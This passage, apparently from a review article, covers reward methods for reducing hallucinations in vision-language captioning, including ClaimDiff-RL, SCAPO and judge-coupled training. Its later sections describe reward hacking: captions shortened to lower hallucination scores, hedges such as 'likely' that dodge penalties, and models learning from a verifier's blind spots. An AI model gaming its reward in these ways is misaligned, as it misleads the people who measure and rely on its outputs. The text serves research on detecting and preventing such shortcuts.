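The results also depended on which model wrote the candidate answers. When LLaVA-1.5-13B learned from preferences between its own answers, it scored 2.74 on mmHal-V but only 26.3 on DeCapBench. With answers from other models, it scored 2.53 and 34.8. A model's own answers contain the errors it needs to unlearn. It may also learn from other models' answers to include details it would have left out. Combining the two sources gave the best result on both tests.

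### ClaimDiff-RL: comparing captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* penalizes omissions as well as false claims. During training, Gemini 3 Pro compares the model's caption with a reference caption that Gemini wrote for the same image, and records the errors in both. A false claim normally has a weight of 1.6, an omission 1.25 and a style error 1.

If Gemini finds *D* differences, and the weighted errors add up to *E<sub>A</sub>* for the model's caption and *E<sub>B</sub>* for the reference, the two versions of the reward are

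$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D} \qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{3.2\,D}$$

Suppose there are five differences. The model's caption gives the jacket the wrong color and leaves out a car, so *E<sub>A</sub>* is 2.85. The reference invents a bench, so *E<sub>B</sub>* is 1.6. The actor-only reward is 0.64 and the relative reward is 0.42. The relative reward also rises when the model mentions something important that the reference missed, which encourages detail.

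The researchers first fine-tuned the model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on Gemini's captions for two million images. The model then wrote eight captions for each training image, and the algorithm, GRPO, made those with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives F1 on CAPability, which tests captions separately for each kind of detail, and average scores on five question-answering tests. The models in the last four rows all started from the fine-tuned model.

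| Version | CAPability, average | Number of objects | Spatial relations | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.0 | 43.5 | 58.9 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuned on Gemini's captions | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| One overall mark, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| One overall mark, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
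| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 63.5 |

Training with the relative reward gave the best captions. The resulting model beat Gemini on counting (48.5) and spatial relations (62.8), although Gemini's average was higher at 75.7. But fine-tuning on captions had weakened the model's question answering, and reinforcement learning only partly restored it. Applying the actor-only reward directly to the original Qwen avoided this problem and raised its question-answering average to 67.5.

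The weights control how much detail the model gives up for accuracy. On a set of 160 images, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts with equal weights for all errors. They averaged 1.60 and 0.76 with the default weights, and 1.32 and 0.92 with stronger weights for serious errors.

### The remaining errors are harder to find

Gemini's and GPT-5.2's counts of the hallucinations in each caption agreed less after the captioning model was trained on these scores, with or without a reference caption. Without one, the rank correlation between the counts fell from 0.419 for the fine-tuned model to 0.321 with the relative reward and 0.256 with the actor-only reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* says the correlation fell because training removed obvious errors and left subtler ones.

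In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this can happen. They had 65 volunteers look for hallucinations in statements about images, with a limit of 20 seconds each. They counted an error as obvious if at least 80% of people recognized it, such as a sky full of clouds described as cloudless. Errors that people often missed or found slowly counted as elusive, such as a boat described as wooden when its material is hard to make out.

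Pang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with a reward for correct answers only. Its error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions about obvious hallucinations, but only from 67% to 43% on questions about elusive ones, which people tend to miss. Elusive errors therefore made up a larger share of the remaining errors. When they increased the penalty for elusive errors, the error rate on those questions fell further, to 35%, and obvious errors did not increase. In a blinded test with ten participants, people noticed this model's hallucinations more often and faster than the original model's.

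A less favorable explanation for the results in *ClaimDiff-RL* is that training removed the errors that Gemini, which supplied the reward, could detect and left those it missed. If GPT-5.2 still detected some of the remaining errors, agreement between the two judges would fall even if those errors were not subtle. The correlations are consistent with either explanation. Comparing GPT-5.2's average count before and after training would help, because a drop similar to Gemini's would suggest that the captions had improved.

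### Shortcuts to a higher score

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to increase its reward without doing the task better. The simplest way to do this with a hallucination score is to write less. When Gemini gave each caption a single overall score in *ClaimDiff-RL*, rewards rose quickly while the captions became much shorter, most of all when Gemini graded them without a reference.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, found the same shortcut when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their score combines the share of objects covered with the absence of hallucinated ones. On MSCOCO images, two methods that spread one reward across the whole response lowered the score from 73.2, GRPO to 66.5 and DAPO to 51.8. Their own method, SCAPO, raised it to 79.6 by using the same object labels but rewarding each sub-sentence separately. SCAPO penalizes a sub-sentence that names an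 absent object and, less severely, one that names no object.

Most of SCAPO's gain came from coverage, which rose from 64.3% to 73.7%, while the hallucination rate fell only from 15.1% to 13.4%. The reward is based on a fixed table that lists which of 160 kinds of object are in each image, so training doesn't involve a judge. However, the reward doesn't penalize a wrong color or an invented object outside the 160 kinds.

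A model can learn to mention more of the objects its reward counts but hardly any more of the others. When Long and colleagues trained with MSCOCO's original annotations instead, coverage measured by those annotations rose from 64.3% to 78.8%, while coverage measured by the longer list of 160 rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

Hedging is another shortcut. FaithScore doesn't score guesses such as "likely a swan", so a model trained on it could avoid penalties by adding "likely" to doubtful claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows about one hedging phrase per 90 words and lowers the reward by roughly 10% for each additional one. The model used 0.89 such phrases per 100 words with this rule and 1.75 without it. Hallucinations and omissions hardly changed.

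Changing a reward to prevent one shortcut can introduce others. In controlled experiments with models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewarding answers for containing the right keywords as evidence could introduce new shortcuts. Checking the meaning of the evidence helped to reduce these shortcuts.

### What does a higher score prove?

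Even without such shortcuts, choosing answers by an imperfect score exaggerates the improvement. Suppose scores and human marks each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.48, the correlation found in FaithScore's own study. The highest-scoring of 64 answers would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average by the score, but only 1.1 by the human marks. The rest of the apparent gain comes from selecting answers that the verifier happened to overrate.

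Training on a verifier's mistakes can make a model hallucinate more. If the verifier tends to accept claims about keyboards on desks when the image shows none, the model can learn to make those claims, and its score will rise while its answers become less faithful. Testing the model again with the same verifier would not reveal the problem. The papers' methods differ in how well they guard against it.

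| Method | Source of the reward | Did people rate the new answers? | Other judge or labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-HalDetect | human labels | yes, for 50 images | none | not measured |
| FGAIF | ChatGPT and LLaVA-1.5 | no | POPE, CHAIR, MMHal-Bench | not measured |
| FeedQuill | several open models | no | GPT-4o in DCScore, CHAIR, mmHal-V | part of DCScore |
| ClaimDiff-RL | Gemini 3 Pro | no, only a sample of Gemini's verdicts | CAPability, GPT-5.2 | missing facts, CAPability |

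M-HalDetect has the most direct evidence of fewer false statements, although the evaluation used only 50 images and did not measure omissions. For FGAIF, the drop on MMHal-Bench is more convincing than the higher FaithScore, because FaithScore normally uses the same verifier as the reward. FeedQuill's evaluation uses a different verifier from its training, but the same researchers designed DCScore, which also rewards accuracy and detail. The large gain on DeCapBench therefore partly shows that the model learned what they chose to measure.

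In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini wrote the fine-tuning captions and the references, supplied the rewards, and counted the errors on the 160 test images. The lower hallucination counts are therefore weaker evidence than the gains on CAPability, which relies on separate annotations. The researchers stopped training every version after 200 steps because performance declined after that.

Some newer methods tie the judge even more closely to the model. Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, start the captioning model and its judge from the same parameters, then gradually update the judge to follow the captioning model. The judge grades captions without seeing the image, using a checklist that another copy of itself wrote from the image, reference captions and some of the new captions. The resulting model won an average of 72.83% of pairwise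 comparisons across five benchmarks. The judge adapts as the captions change, but it may also acquire the captioning model's blind spots, so it is especially important to evaluate the result with a separate judge or human raters.
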